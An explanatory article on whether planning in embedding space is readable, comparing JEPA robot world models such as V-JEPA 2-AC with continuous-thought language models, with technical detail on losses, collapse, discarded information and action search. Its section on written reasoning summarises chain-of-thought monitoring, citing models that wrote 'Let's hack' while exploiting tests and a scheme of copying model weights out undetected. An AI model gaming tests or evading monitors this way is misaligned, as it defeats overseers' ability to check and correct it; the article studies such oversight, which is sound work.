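# Joint-embedding world models and latent-reasoning language models: how readable is planning in embedding space?

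## What are joint-embedding world models and continuous-thought language models, and why compare them?

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a neural-network design that predicts the future as lists of numbers rather than pictures. Engineers use it, among other things, to plan robot movements. A continuous-thought language model carries out the intermediate steps of its reasoning as lists of numbers, instead of writing them out as text like other language models. Both designs date from the 2020s, and both make it hard to check a machine's plan before the machine acts on it, because a person cannot read the numbers by looking at them.

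Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup across a table. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model from Meta that turns each camera frame into a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, about 360,000 in all. A planner using this model takes the grid for the current frame and a candidate arm movement, then computes the grid that would follow. It never generates an image of the moved cup. Now suppose a language model has to work out 17 × 24 + 9. An ordinary model can write that 17 × 24 is 408 and that 408 plus 9 is 417, so a reader can follow the steps and catch mistakes. A continuous-thought model passes vectors from step to step and prints only 417. Something in those vectors presumably serves the same purpose as the 408, but finding it takes special tools, which may fail.

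### World models, latents and rollouts

In robotics, a world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, often given an action. According to *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), an agent can run such a model forward to try out futures and plan. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which proposed the JEPA design, Yann LeCun traces the idea in psychology to Kenneth Craik in 1943 and notes that control engineers have used such models since the 1950s. Outside robotics, the term is now used more loosely. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in an article by 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, that it has come to mean whatever existing AI systems lack.

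The grid of numbers for a camera frame is a latent, also called an embedding, which is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input or a predicted state. The network that turns an observation into a latent is the encoder. The encoder rearranges the information in the observation to make prediction easier, but it need not compress it. V-JEPA 2's latent contains more numbers than the frame it represents, a 256 by 256 pixel colour image with 196,608 values.

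The predictor is the network that computes the next latent from earlier latents and, in a planner, an action. Write E for the encoder, P for the predictor, x₁ for the present frame, and a₁ and a₂ for two successive actions. Leaving out some inputs, such as the position of the arm, the calculation runs:

- z₁ = E(x₁), the latent of what the camera shows now
- ẑ₂ = P(z₁, a₁), the predicted latent after the first action
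- ẑ₃ = P(ẑ₂, a₂), the predicted latent after the second

The last line uses the predictor's own output as its input. A sequence of predictions made this way is a rollout, which researchers often call "imagination". Only the first line uses camera input, so an error in ẑ₂ carries over into ẑ₃.

A JEPA predicts latents, while a generative model predicts the observation itself, such as the pixels of a video or, in an ordinary language model, the next word. A JEPA encodes two related inputs, say an earlier and a later piece of video, predicts the later latent from the earlier one, and measures the distance between its prediction and the actual later latent. LeCun calls the design non-generative because it "cannot easily be used to predict y from x", where x and y are the raw inputs. He considers this limitation worth accepting because nobody can predict the texture of a carpet or the ripples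 on a pond pixel by pixel, and a model trained to do so will use up capacity on those details. Assran and colleagues give the example of every blade of grass in a field, and suspect that the amount of computation needed to generate video has also kept researchers from planning with video generators.

An overseer can watch a generative world model's forecast because it is a video. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) states that in a JEPA planner "nothing is reconstructed". The planner compares predicted latents with the latent of the goal, without needing a picture. Continuous-thought language models fall in between because they work in latents and then generate an answer in words.

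### LeCun's 2022 proposal

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not propose the JEPA as a free-standing video model. It was to be the centrepiece of a complete agent. His paper is a position paper, which claims no priority for the parts and offers a way to assemble them. Four modules do most of the work:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model predicts the states that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions.
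- The cost module gives each state a single number, the energy, which is high when the state is bad for the agent or far from its goal.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for one with a low total energy.

Two further modules support them, a short-term memory and a "configurator" that sets up the others for the task at hand.

When the agent plans, perception supplies a starting state and the actor proposes actions a[0] to a[T]. The world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their energies, C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]). The actor then revises the actions to reduce the sum. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, which makes this search efficient because the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total. Once the search converges, the agent carries out the first action or the first few, observes the world again, and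 replans. Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. LeCun's change is to have the agent learn its world model, and part of its cost, from data.

Such an agent is "objective-driven" in the sense that it acts by searching for low cost, so its designers have to define what counts as cost. LeCun divides the cost module into an intrinsic cost, which designers fix and learning cannot change, and a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. Meta AI's plain-language preview, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), lists damage to the agent and "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the things the intrinsic cost could register. LeCun bases his later claims for the design's safety on this arrangement.

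LeCun also calls the search a form of reasoning, using the word broadly for any process that looks for a low-energy solution. The comparison with language models would make little sense without that broad use. The same agent can also act without searching. In what LeCun calls Mode 1, a reactive policy maps the perceived state straight to an action. He calls planning Mode 2, and suggests training the reactive policy to imitate the results of earlier planning. An agent that has learned a skill this way can use it without producing a rollout, so an overseer who relied on reading rollouts would have nothing to read.

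Working planners such as V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA implement only part of the scheme. They use an encoder, a predictor, a search over actions, and a cost function that measures the distance to the latent of a goal image. FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, develops both, and its RoboJEPA, from October 2026, has the largest JEPA predictor yet trained, with 8 billion parameters. LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and founded AMI to build world models, with a reported $1 billion seed round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

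### Why written reasoning helps an overseer

The concern about reasoning in vectors comes from research on language models. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out as text before its answer, like the remark about 408 above. Users first got models to write one by asking them to think step by step. Developers then began to use reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards the final result, to train "reasoning models" that write long chains before they answer or act.

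In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that this habit gives overseers an unusual opportunity. Their argument starts with the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token up through a stack of layers. At each layer, it can use what it has computed for earlier tokens, but only at lower layers. Information from a late layer can therefore reach an early one only through the output, when the model writes a token and that token enters the bottom of the stack on the next pass.

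So when a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the stack can hold, the model has to write some of its intermediate results into the text, which acts as working memory. A short sum may fit within the stack, but the reasoning for a long scheme, such as copying the model's own weights out of a company's computers undetected, probably would not. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether all the most serious harms need that much reasoning.

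The architectural argument shows only that information must pass through the tokens. People might still be unable to understand them, because a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. The claim that people can understand them rests on observation. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing before they learn to reason at length, and in practice they keep using words much as people do. Korbak and colleagues combine the two claims in what they call the externalized reasoning property: for hard enough tasks, "Transformers must use chain of thought as a form of working memory", and by default humans can understand it.

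An automated monitor can therefore read the chain and flag a suspicious step before the model acts. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written phrases as plain as "Let's hack". The chain may be more revealing than the answer because training rewards answers for looking helpful and harmless, whereas in the simplest case nothing rewards the chain for how it looks. Models also tend to write out reasoning even when they don't need to, so a monitor can catch some misbehaviour on easy tasks too. But on those tasks, a chain with no suspicious steps is little proof of good behaviour, since the whole calculation may have taken place inside the stack. Even on hard tasks, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, and it could be the harmless part.

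Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers happen to build and train their models. They name four ways to lose it:

- More reinforcement learning on results alone could let the chain drift away from legible English, since a correct answer earns the reward however odd the text before it.
- Developers could train the chain directly, for instance to be short or inoffensive, and so teach a model to write acceptable reasoning that no longer matches how it reaches its decisions.
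- Pressure could leak in from the side. The same weights write the chain and the answer, so training that polishes answers may polish chains as well.
- New architectures could remove the need for text.

The last of these is the most direct threat because it undermines the architectural half of the argument. Coconut, the continuous-thought model of Hao and colleagues (2024), feeds a vector back in as input in place of a word, and the recurrent-depth model of Geiping and colleagues (2025) runs the same layers several times before producing each word. Both give information a path from late layers back to early ones that an ordinary transformer lacks. Korbak and colleagues write that such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts", and would then lose the safety benefit of a readable chain of thought even if nobody had trained them to hide anything.

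A JEPA rollout has the same loop. The predictor outputs a latent and takes it back as input, for as many steps as the planner looks ahead. The reasoning of Korbak and colleagues implies that a monitor that reads text can't follow this process at all. But their paper is about language models, and a robot planner differs in ways that could matter. Its latents represent scenes that a camera could photograph, and people give it its goal as a picture. Whether it deserves the same suspicion depends on what people can read out of each system.

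### Three tests of readability

A system may be readable in one sense and opaque in another, so it helps to ask three questions separately.

The naming test is whether the latent stands for something a person could name. LeCun illustrates the JEPA with a video of a car approaching a fork in the road. The latent might represent the car's position, orientation and velocity, which all have names, and leave out the trees along the road. But nothing in training requires a network to divide up the world as people do, and some of its numbers may track a mixture of shading, motion and camera angle that no language has a word for. Text can also fail this test if a model comes to use words as a private code.

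The extraction test is whether a tool can recover the content from a latent, and the most important tools for this are probes and decoders. A probe is a small model trained to read one chosen property from a latent. Assran and colleagues use probes to measure how well their encoder captures the actions in a video. A decoder is a separately trained network that turns latents into pictures or text for people to inspect. Zholus and colleagues use one to show what RoboJEPA's rollouts look like. A negative result is hard to interpret because the content may be present in a form that the tool is too simple to extract.

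A readout is faithful if the content it extracts matches what the system's choice depends on. The choice is a sequence of actions in a planner and an answer in a language model. In both cases, extraction alone cannot show that a readout is faithful, so the experimenter has to change the content and see whether the choice changes with it. Korbak and colleagues propose a version of this check for text, in which the experimenter alters the chain of thought and sees whether the final answer changes. If it seldom does, the model may be making little use of the written reasoning as working memory.

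A thermostat can pass the extraction test and fail the faithfulness test if it displays the outdoor temperature but switches the boiler according to a sensor in the hall. The displayed number is accurate and easy to read. On cold mornings it falls, the hall cools and the boiler starts, so a resident could conclude that the boiler responds to the number. Warming the outdoor sensor by hand would correct the mistake, because the number would rise and the boiler would carry on as before. Similarly, a probe that recovers the colour of the cup from a planner's latent doesn't show that the planner uses the colour. Testing that requires changing the colour in the latent and checking whether the arm moves differently.

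## How does a JEPA learn without reconstructing pixels, and what information does it discard?

A probe can recover the colour of a cup from a latent only if the encoder stored it there. Training determines what the encoder keeps, and a JEPA's training objective does not require the latent to contain enough information to reconstruct the scene. The network therefore does not have to model details such as carpet texture and ripples, but its latents may also lack information an overseer would want.

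### Predicting the hidden parts of a video

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on 22 million videos, without labels or action data. At every training step, the model predicts the latents of a hidden part of a clip from the visible part.

1. The training program cuts the clip into patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels and two consecutive frames. A 16-frame clip at 256 by 256 pixels gives 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 patches.
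2. It drops some of the patches. Call what remains x and the full clip y.
3. The encoder turns x into one vector for each visible patch.
4. The predictor receives these vectors along with "mask tokens", which are learned vectors marking where and when the missing patches belong. It outputs a guess at the latent of each missing patch.
5. A second copy of the encoder processes the full clip y. Its latents at the hidden positions are the targets.
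6. The program measures the distance between guesses and targets, and adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, a paper on the model's successor, write out the quantity that training minimises. In slightly simplified notation it is:

L = (1/|M|) Σ ‖ P(E(x), Δ)ᵢ − sg(Ē(y)ᵢ) ‖₁, summed over every i in M

- M is the set of hidden patches, |M| is their number, and i picks out one of them.
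- E is the encoder, P the predictor and Δ the mask tokens.
- Ē is the second copy of the encoder.
- ‖ ‖₁ is the L1 distance, the sum of the differences between two vectors with their signs removed. Between (2, 5) and (3, 3) it is 1 + 2 = 3.
- sg is the stop-gradient. When the program works out how to change the weights, it treats whatever stands inside sg as a fixed number.

Because of the stop-gradient, training never adjusts Ē directly to reduce the loss. Instead, each weight w̄ in Ē is a running average of the matching weight w in E, updated by w̄ ← m·w̄ + (1 − m)·w, where m is slightly below 1. The targets therefore come from a smoothed, somewhat out-of-date version of E.

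### Collapse and its remedies

If the encoder outputs the same vector, say all zeros, for every clip, then the targets are all zeros too, and the predictor can reach zero loss by always outputting zeros. Researchers call this representation collapse. A model that predicts pixels can't reach zero loss this way, because its target is the video itself.

V-JEPA 2 relies on the stop-gradient and the averaged encoder to avoid collapse. Without the stop-gradient, training could reduce the loss by moving the targets towards the predictions as well as the predictions towards the targets, and moving the targets this way tends to make all latents alike. The two devices block that movement, but an encoder that gave every input the same latent would still have zero loss, because its average would do the same. The devices work in practice, but theory only partly explains why. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues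 (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that training with them does not in general minimise any well-defined objective. Most JEPAs still use them, according to *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026).

Another way to prevent collapse is to freeze a pretrained encoder, since fixed targets cannot collapse. DINO-WM, a planner from 2025, takes its latents from DINOv2, an existing image encoder, and trains only a predictor on top. Its latents therefore contain only the information that DINOv2 kept. In its second stage, V-JEPA 2-AC likewise freezes V-JEPA 2's encoder and trains a new predictor on robot data.

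LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues published in March 2026, makes collapse itself expensive. It is a small model, with 15 million parameters and 192 numbers per latent, and its encoder and predictor learn together from raw pixels. The loss has two terms:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual latents of the next frame. The second measures how far the latents in a training batch, Z, depart from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to 192 dimensions. Testing that directly is hard, so SIGReg projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions and compares their distribution along each one with an ordinary bell curve. The Cramér-Wold theorem justifies this approach, since it implies that a distribution is Gaussian exactly when all its one-dimensional projections are. A collapsed encoder would produce a single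 spike along every direction, giving a large penalty. λ, normally 0.1, sets the weight of the penalty. LeWorldModel needs neither a stop-gradient nor an averaged encoder.

*QQWorld* (Yu, Hu and Xu, 2026) analyses how the penalty acts on a single latent. One part pushes the latent away from others in the batch, which prevents collapse, and another pulls it towards the centre, but this pull weakens for latents that are far out. In a trained LeWorldModel, 31.5% of latents lay beyond a distance that only 10% of samples from a true Gaussian would exceed. The penalty therefore keeps latents apart more reliably than it gives them the intended Gaussian distribution.

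The method also works on ordinary video. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) used the same penalty to train a video encoder. The encoder used 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation than V-JEPA 2 models trained on the same data, and matched or beat them.

### A cup and a random light

These remedies all keep latents different from one another, but none specifies which differences to keep. The prediction loss favours some differences over others, as a small example shows.

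Suppose a camera films a cup that moves one centimetre to the right in every frame, so its next position follows from its present one. A new coin toss in each frame sets a light beside the cup to +1 or −1. If the latent includes the light, the predictor has to make a guess, g, at its next value. The expected L1 error is ½|g − 1| + ½|g + 1|, which equals 1 for any g between −1 and +1. The expected squared error, the kind LeWorldModel uses, is 1 + g², which is at least 1. If the encoder drops the light, this error disappears.

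The prediction loss penalises the encoder for keeping the light, but it is the same whether the encoder keeps or discards the cup. Collapse is possible because nothing in this loss alone stops the encoder from discarding both.

We now give the latent two numbers and add a crude anti-collapse term, a penalty λ for each number that stays constant or repeats the other.

| The latent keeps | Prediction error | Penalty | Total |
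|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 2λ | 2λ |
| the cup | 0 | λ | λ |
| the light | 1 | λ | 1 + λ |
| the cup and the light | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For any λ above zero, keeping the cup lowers the loss. Once λ exceeds 1, keeping the light as well gives the lowest loss, because an unused number now adds more to the loss than a wrong guess does. But if a plate also moves predictably across the table, the latent can hold the cup and the plate with a total loss of zero, and it discards the light however large λ is. So whether the latent keeps the light depends on the latent's size and what else is in the scene.

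Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a version of this with trained networks. Each image was 12 by 12 pixels, with a predictable moving background and a corner patch that took one of two values at random. An agent earned a reward when its action matched the patch, so it needed to see only the patch. A probe on the JEPA's latent recovered the patch 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The latent still varied along roughly 40 independent directions, so it had not collapsed. An encoder trained to reconstruct the pixels kept the patch perfectly. Enlarging the JEPA's latent from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the probe's accuracy only to 56%, while training with the reward as an extra signal raised it to 100%.

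The patch in that experiment had no effect on anything else in the picture, but real signals often affect other things. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a traffic light whose colour nobody can predict but which helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off. If the light in the table-top example moves the cup two units to the right after +1 and two to the left after −1, a latent that holds the cup without the light gives an expected L1 error of 2, because the predictor has no information about which way the cup will go. Adding the light to the latent removes that error but adds an error of 1 for the light itself.

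Levy and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions including a fixed latent capacity, training favours the features whose present values together carry the most information about their own next values. To test this, they trained JEPAs on pairs of photographs with a small random light beside them. At each step, the program replaced one photograph, and the researchers varied how often the light determined which one. The more often it did, the better a probe could recover the light's state, although that state stayed unpredictable.

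The same rule can remove information that matters. Levy and colleagues use it to explain why another group's JEPA, trained on the video game Pong, kept the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball. The score is nearly certain to stay the same from one frame to the next. The experiments by Levy and colleagues and by Pendharkar use small artificial scenes, so they show that JEPAs can lose important information this way but don't measure how often this happens in a model like V-JEPA 2.

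Information can also be lost before or after the encoder selects what to keep. A sharp still image shows where things are but not how fast they are moving, so a latent computed from one frame contains no velocity. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) confirms this for the published LeWorldModel weights, although a predictor that receives several latents in a row can infer motion from their differences. The predictor outputs only one guess, even when several futures are possible. Under squared error, its best guess for the coin-toss light is 0, a value the light never has. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) points out that such a predictor doesn't indicate where it is uncertain, and proposes one that can produce several different completions.

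### What an overseer cannot get back

A tool that inspects latents cannot recover information the encoder has discarded. If two scenes x and x′ differ only in the colour of a light, and the encoder discards that colour, then E(x) = E(x′), and any tool D gives D(E(x)) = D(E(x′)). A decoder might still draw the light, but it would choose a colour that was common in its training data. An overseer can check the camera image for the present scene, but not for the predicted states in a rollout, which have no camera image.

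The planner also cannot use a traffic light that its latents leave out, unless some other input registers it. A missing feature therefore cannot be part of a hidden plan, but it can cause an accident. A robot could drive through a red light, and nobody could have predicted this from its latents.

This can happen even when the predictor is accurate. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, calls a latent sufficient for a purpose if it preserves every distinction the purpose requires, and argues that a latent can be sufficient for prediction but not for control. Let h be an agent's history of observations and actions, and let Q\*(h, a) be the most reward it can still obtain if it takes action a next. Two histories can lead to identical forecasts of future observations but have different values of Q\*. In Pendharkar's example, the patch's present value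 doesn't help predict later images, but it determines which action earns the reward now.

Kim's argument restates established results from control theory and reports no new experiment. It applies especially to a JEPA, because a JEPA predicts its own latents. A low loss shows that the model accurately predicts the information it has kept, but the loss doesn't measure what the model has discarded. Anti-collapse terms don't solve this problem. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) observes that they can keep latents well spread out while the effects of the agent's actions remain poorly represented. Kim therefore wants researchers to test planning directly, and lists reliance on probe scores or prediction accuracy as a common mistake. Another of Kim's propositions is that, without further assumptions, observational data cannot determine what would have happened if someone had acted differently. This limit applies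 to V-JEPA 2's encoder, which was trained only on such data.

### How much fine detail survives

A latent can also contain information that simple tools cannot extract. Mur-Labadia and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a single linear layer on its latents to mark out the objects in photographs. The layer scored 22.2 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct regions. They suspected that the low score was due to the training loss, which covers only the hidden patches. It does not require a visible patch's latent to describe that patch, so the network can use that latent to collect information about the whole clip.

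V-JEPA 2.1 extends the loss to the visible patches. In a 300-million-parameter model, this change raised the overlap score to 33.8 but lowered accuracy at recognising actions from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the loss at several depths of the encoder recovered most of the lost accuracy and raised the overlap score to 38.6. The largest version, which has 2 billion parameters and was trained on more images, reached an overlap score of 47.9 and an accuracy of 77.7%.

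Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, tested whether an encoder has to reconstruct pixels to keep fine detail, as V-JEPA 2's weak result might suggest. They compared four frozen encoders of about 300 million parameters each: the two V-JEPA models; VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels; and Google's VideoPrism, which learns by matching videos with text and by masked prediction. They gave each encoder a probe of the same size and design to recognise 174 kinds of action in short clips, then used a linear probe to estimate an object's position in a simulated robot environment. Finally, they paired each encoder with an identical predictor and planner and had it open a drawer and close a door.

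| Encoder | Actions recognised | Error in object position | Planning successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 71.8% | 11.4 mm | 59 of 60 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 70.1% | 9.8 mm | 58 of 60 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.8% | 18.3 mm | 21 of 60 |
| VideoPrism | 29.9% | 20.8 mm | 19 of 60 |

The most direct test of fine detail used 1,992 clips of people pretending to do something, such as picking up an object without gripping it, where often the only clue is that the fingers never touch the object. Both V-JEPA models beat VideoMAEv2 on nearly every kind of pretence, and the gap was widest where the missing contact was the only clue. A JEPA's latent can therefore keep small details if they have visible consequences. This fits the account of Levy and colleagues, since contact helps predict whether the object will move.

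Alrasheed and colleagues also found that a latent can become useless while barely changing. When they blanked out half of each clip in small blocks, VideoPrism's latents kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the originals, but its accuracy fell to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's latents changed more, but its accuracy was still 46.1%. An overseer therefore could not conclude from the similarity of two latents alone that they held the same usable information.

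The four encoders differ in training videos, image resolution and clip length as well as training objective, so Alrasheed and colleagues treat the results as consistent with an effect of the objective but don't claim to have isolated it. The amount of video is an unlikely explanation, because the first V-JEPA, trained on about a tenth as many clips as V-JEPA 2, recognised 70.3% of the actions. Pixel reconstruction showed a relative strength on a second set of videos, filmed in kitchens. VideoMAEv2's latents separated clips of the same action with different objects, such as taking a plate and taking a cup, better than clips of different actions. The two V-JEPA 2 models separated clips of different actions better.

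## How does a V-JEPA planner choose an action?

V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from videos with no record of actions, so it cannot by itself predict the effect of moving a robot's arm. V-JEPA 2-AC ("action-conditioned") adds a predictor that Assran and colleagues trained on robot recordings. To choose an action, it predicts the results of thousands of small arm movements and searches for one whose result is close to the latent of a goal picture.

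### Learning what actions do

The new predictor is a transformer with about 300 million parameters. It was trained on recordings from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. Assran and colleagues used just under 62 hours of it, though Zholus and colleagues put the total nearer 26. Both figures are a tiny fraction of the million hours of video used to train the encoder. The recordings include failed attempts, and the predictor received no information about what the operator was trying to do or whether it worked.

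Each training example is a four-second clip of 16 frames. The frozen encoder turns each frame into a latent, z. A second vector, s, describes the arm in seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action, a, is the change in those seven numbers from one frame to the next. Unlike latents, actions therefore have a plain physical meaning, and anyone who knows the format can read "4 cm to the left, gripper closing" from the numbers.

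Training minimises the sum of two losses, written here without the arm's state:

- **Teacher forcing:** (1/15) Σ ‖ẑₖ₊₁ − zₖ₊₁‖₁, summed over k from 1 to 15. The predictor receives the true latents up to frame k and predicts the next one.
- **Rollout:** ‖P(P(z₁, a₁), a₂) − z₃‖₁. The predictor receives only the first latent, and has to use its own prediction of the second to predict the third.

Teacher forcing alone would never train the predictor on its own output. Neither loss involves a goal, so the predictor learns only what follows from an action, and the same weights work with any goal image a person supplies later.

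### Energy and search

When the robot plans, the encoder turns the current camera frame into z and the goal image into z_g. The energy of a sequence of T actions is

energy(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) is the latent at the end of the rollout. The energy adds up 360,448 differences between the predicted scene and the goal, one for each number in a latent. It scores only the last state, not every state along the way as LeCun proposed, so two rollouts that end in the same latent have the same energy, even if one brings the arm much closer to somebody's hand.

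The planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest energy. The robot carries out only the first action, then takes a new frame and replans.

The search uses the cross-entropy method, which samples candidate actions at random, keeps the best, and samples again around them. A version with a single number shows how it works. Suppose the gripper can only slide along a rail. It is at 0, and the goal is at 0.10 metres. The latent is simply the gripper's position, and the predictor is perfect, so action a leads to position a. The energy is then |a − 0.10|. The first round draws five candidates and keeps the best two:

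| Candidate action | Energy | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.14 | no |
| 0 | 0.10 | no |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | no |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | yes |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | yes |

The method refits its bell curve to a mean of 0.09, halfway between 0.06 and 0.12, and a spread of 0.03, the distance from the mean to each. About two thirds of the next round's candidates will fall between 0.06 and 0.12. After the last round, the robot carries out the mean. If the search stopped after this first round, the gripper would move 0.09, which has an energy of 0.01, lower than the energy of any of the five candidates. The search did not test 0.09, so the robot can carry out a movement whose result the planner has not predicted.

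In each of ten rounds, V-JEPA 2-AC draws 800 candidate actions, keeps the ten with the lowest energy, and refits the mean and spread of its sampling distribution to those ten. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones are unusual in the training data. They set the planning horizon T to 1, so each rollout is a single prediction.

Real energies are less clear-cut than those in the example. For one reaching task, Assran and colleagues mapped the energy of movements along two axes. The energies formed a fairly smooth bowl, which suits this kind of search. The arm had to move 10 cm to match the goal image, but a movement of about 5 cm had the lowest energy. Energies across the map ranged only from roughly 0.40 to 0.44, apparently as averages over the latent's numbers. So most of the distance to the goal latent remained whichever way the arm moved, and the choice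 of movement depended on energy differences of a few hundredths.

### What a complete log of one decision would contain

The planner tests 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, so it runs 8,000 rollouts to choose each action. The predicted latents from these rollouts contain about 2.9 billion numbers, which would fill 5.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. The latents from a pick-and-place trial of 18 actions would fill about 100 gigabytes.

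Nobody would need to store all of that. The predictor involves no random sampling, so anyone with the weights can recompute a latent from its inputs. A complete log would need only:

- the camera frame, the arm's state and the goal image
- the exact versions of the encoder and predictor
- the 8,000 candidate actions and their energies
- the mean and spread after each round
- the action the robot carried out, with its own predicted latent and energy, which the planner would have to compute specially

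Apart from the images and one latent, the log contains about 64,000 numbers. An investigator could use it to replay the decision and see which movements the planner rejected and by what margin, but not why one predicted latent was closer to the goal than another. Since the energy is a sum, the investigator could split it among the 256 grid cells to find where in the picture the prediction and the goal differed most, but would need a probe or a decoder to describe what differed there.

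### Results on real robots

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two labs, neither of which appears in Droid. They did not train the model further for either lab, and each lab used a single uncalibrated camera. Each lab ran ten trials of every task, varying details such as the object's location and the arm's starting pose. The researchers compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a model that maps camera images and a goal image directly to actions. Octo had learned by imitating more than a million robot recordings, and the researchers trained it further on Droid.

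| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure averages 20 trials, so a gap of five or ten points means little, but the gaps on the cup tasks are far larger. The robot succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, even though placing starts with a grasp. The two tasks used different goal images, which may partly explain this.

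A second comparison used Cosmos, a video generator with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on Droid so that it could predict the effects of actions. They ran the same kind of search with it on the same type of graphics card. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose one action with 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800. That is 0.3 seconds per candidate for Cosmos and 0.002 for V-JEPA 2-AC. In the lab that tested both, Cosmos reached 80% of target positions but never completed a pick-and-place, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of pick-and-place trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Because Cosmos had only a tenth as many candidates, the test doesn't show which model predicts better. It does show that planning by generating video is slow, since a single pick-and-place with Cosmos would take over an hour.

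V-JEPA 2-AC's planning depends heavily on the camera's position. The model isn't given that position, so its predictor has to infer from the picture which way "10 cm to the left" points. Often the robot's base is out of view, and the direction then can't be determined from the picture. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. They also measured the problem by moving the arm at random, using each new frame as the goal for the frame before it, and comparing the lowest-energy action with the real one. For movements of about 5 cm, the average error was 1.6 cm. Nearly all of it was a rotation, which grew steadily as the camera moved around the table. They found this systematic error from the planner's actions and energies alone, without interpreting any latents. An operator could correct it by rotating every action the other way, although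 the researchers did not do this in their trials.

### Which design choices matter

In *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied which components help planners of this family. They started from DINO-WM, changed one component at a time, and tested the resulting planners in simulated mazes, pushing tasks and kitchens, and on recordings of a real Franka arm.

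One of their comparisons tested the kind of search LeCun had proposed, which calculates how to improve an action instead of sampling many. It did very well in Metaworld, a set of simulated arm tasks where the arm can move almost straight to the goal. It did badly in mazes, where the route may first lead away from the goal and the search gets stuck in a local minimum. It also did worse on the real-robot recordings. The cross-entropy method did best overall, which helps explain why working planners sample thousands of actions. This method worked better with the L2 distance, which squares the differences and so gives large ones more weight, than with the L1 distance that V-JEPA 2-AC uses.

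Predictors trained on latents from DINO image encoders planned better than those trained on V-JEPA latents, probably because DINO separates objects more precisely. Larger models improved planning only on real-robot data. In simulation they sometimes made it worse, and Terver and colleagues suggest this is because a larger latent space makes it harder for the search to tell neighbouring states apart. The best rollout length for training was two steps in simulation and six for Droid.

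Their combined design scored 48.2 on the real-robot recordings, against 42.9 for V-JEPA 2-AC. This score measures how closely the planner's actions match the recorded ones, not how often the planner succeeds. On placing objects in a simulated kitchen, V-JEPA 2-AC scored slightly higher, 33.1% to 30.7%, but the difference is well within the noise.

Terver and colleagues also found that a model could accurately predict the results of a long series of actions and still fail at planning. An overseer who checks that rollouts look realistic therefore tests only the predictor. The choice of action also depends on the energy and the search, and either can fail even when the predictions are good.

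### Who supplies the sub-goals?

In the pick-and-place trials, the researchers, not V-JEPA 2-AC, set the order of events. They gave the planner three pictures: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, switching automatically.

The planner needed this help because it looks only one step ahead. Suppose the cup is on the left of the table, and the goal image shows it on the right with the arm beside it. Moving the arm right makes the scene look more like the goal immediately, while moving it left to fetch the cup makes the scene look less like the goal. A greedy search therefore moves the arm right without the cup. Looking further ahead could solve this, but prediction errors build up with every step, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially.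 With ten options per step, there are 10 one-step plans and 100,000 five-step plans.

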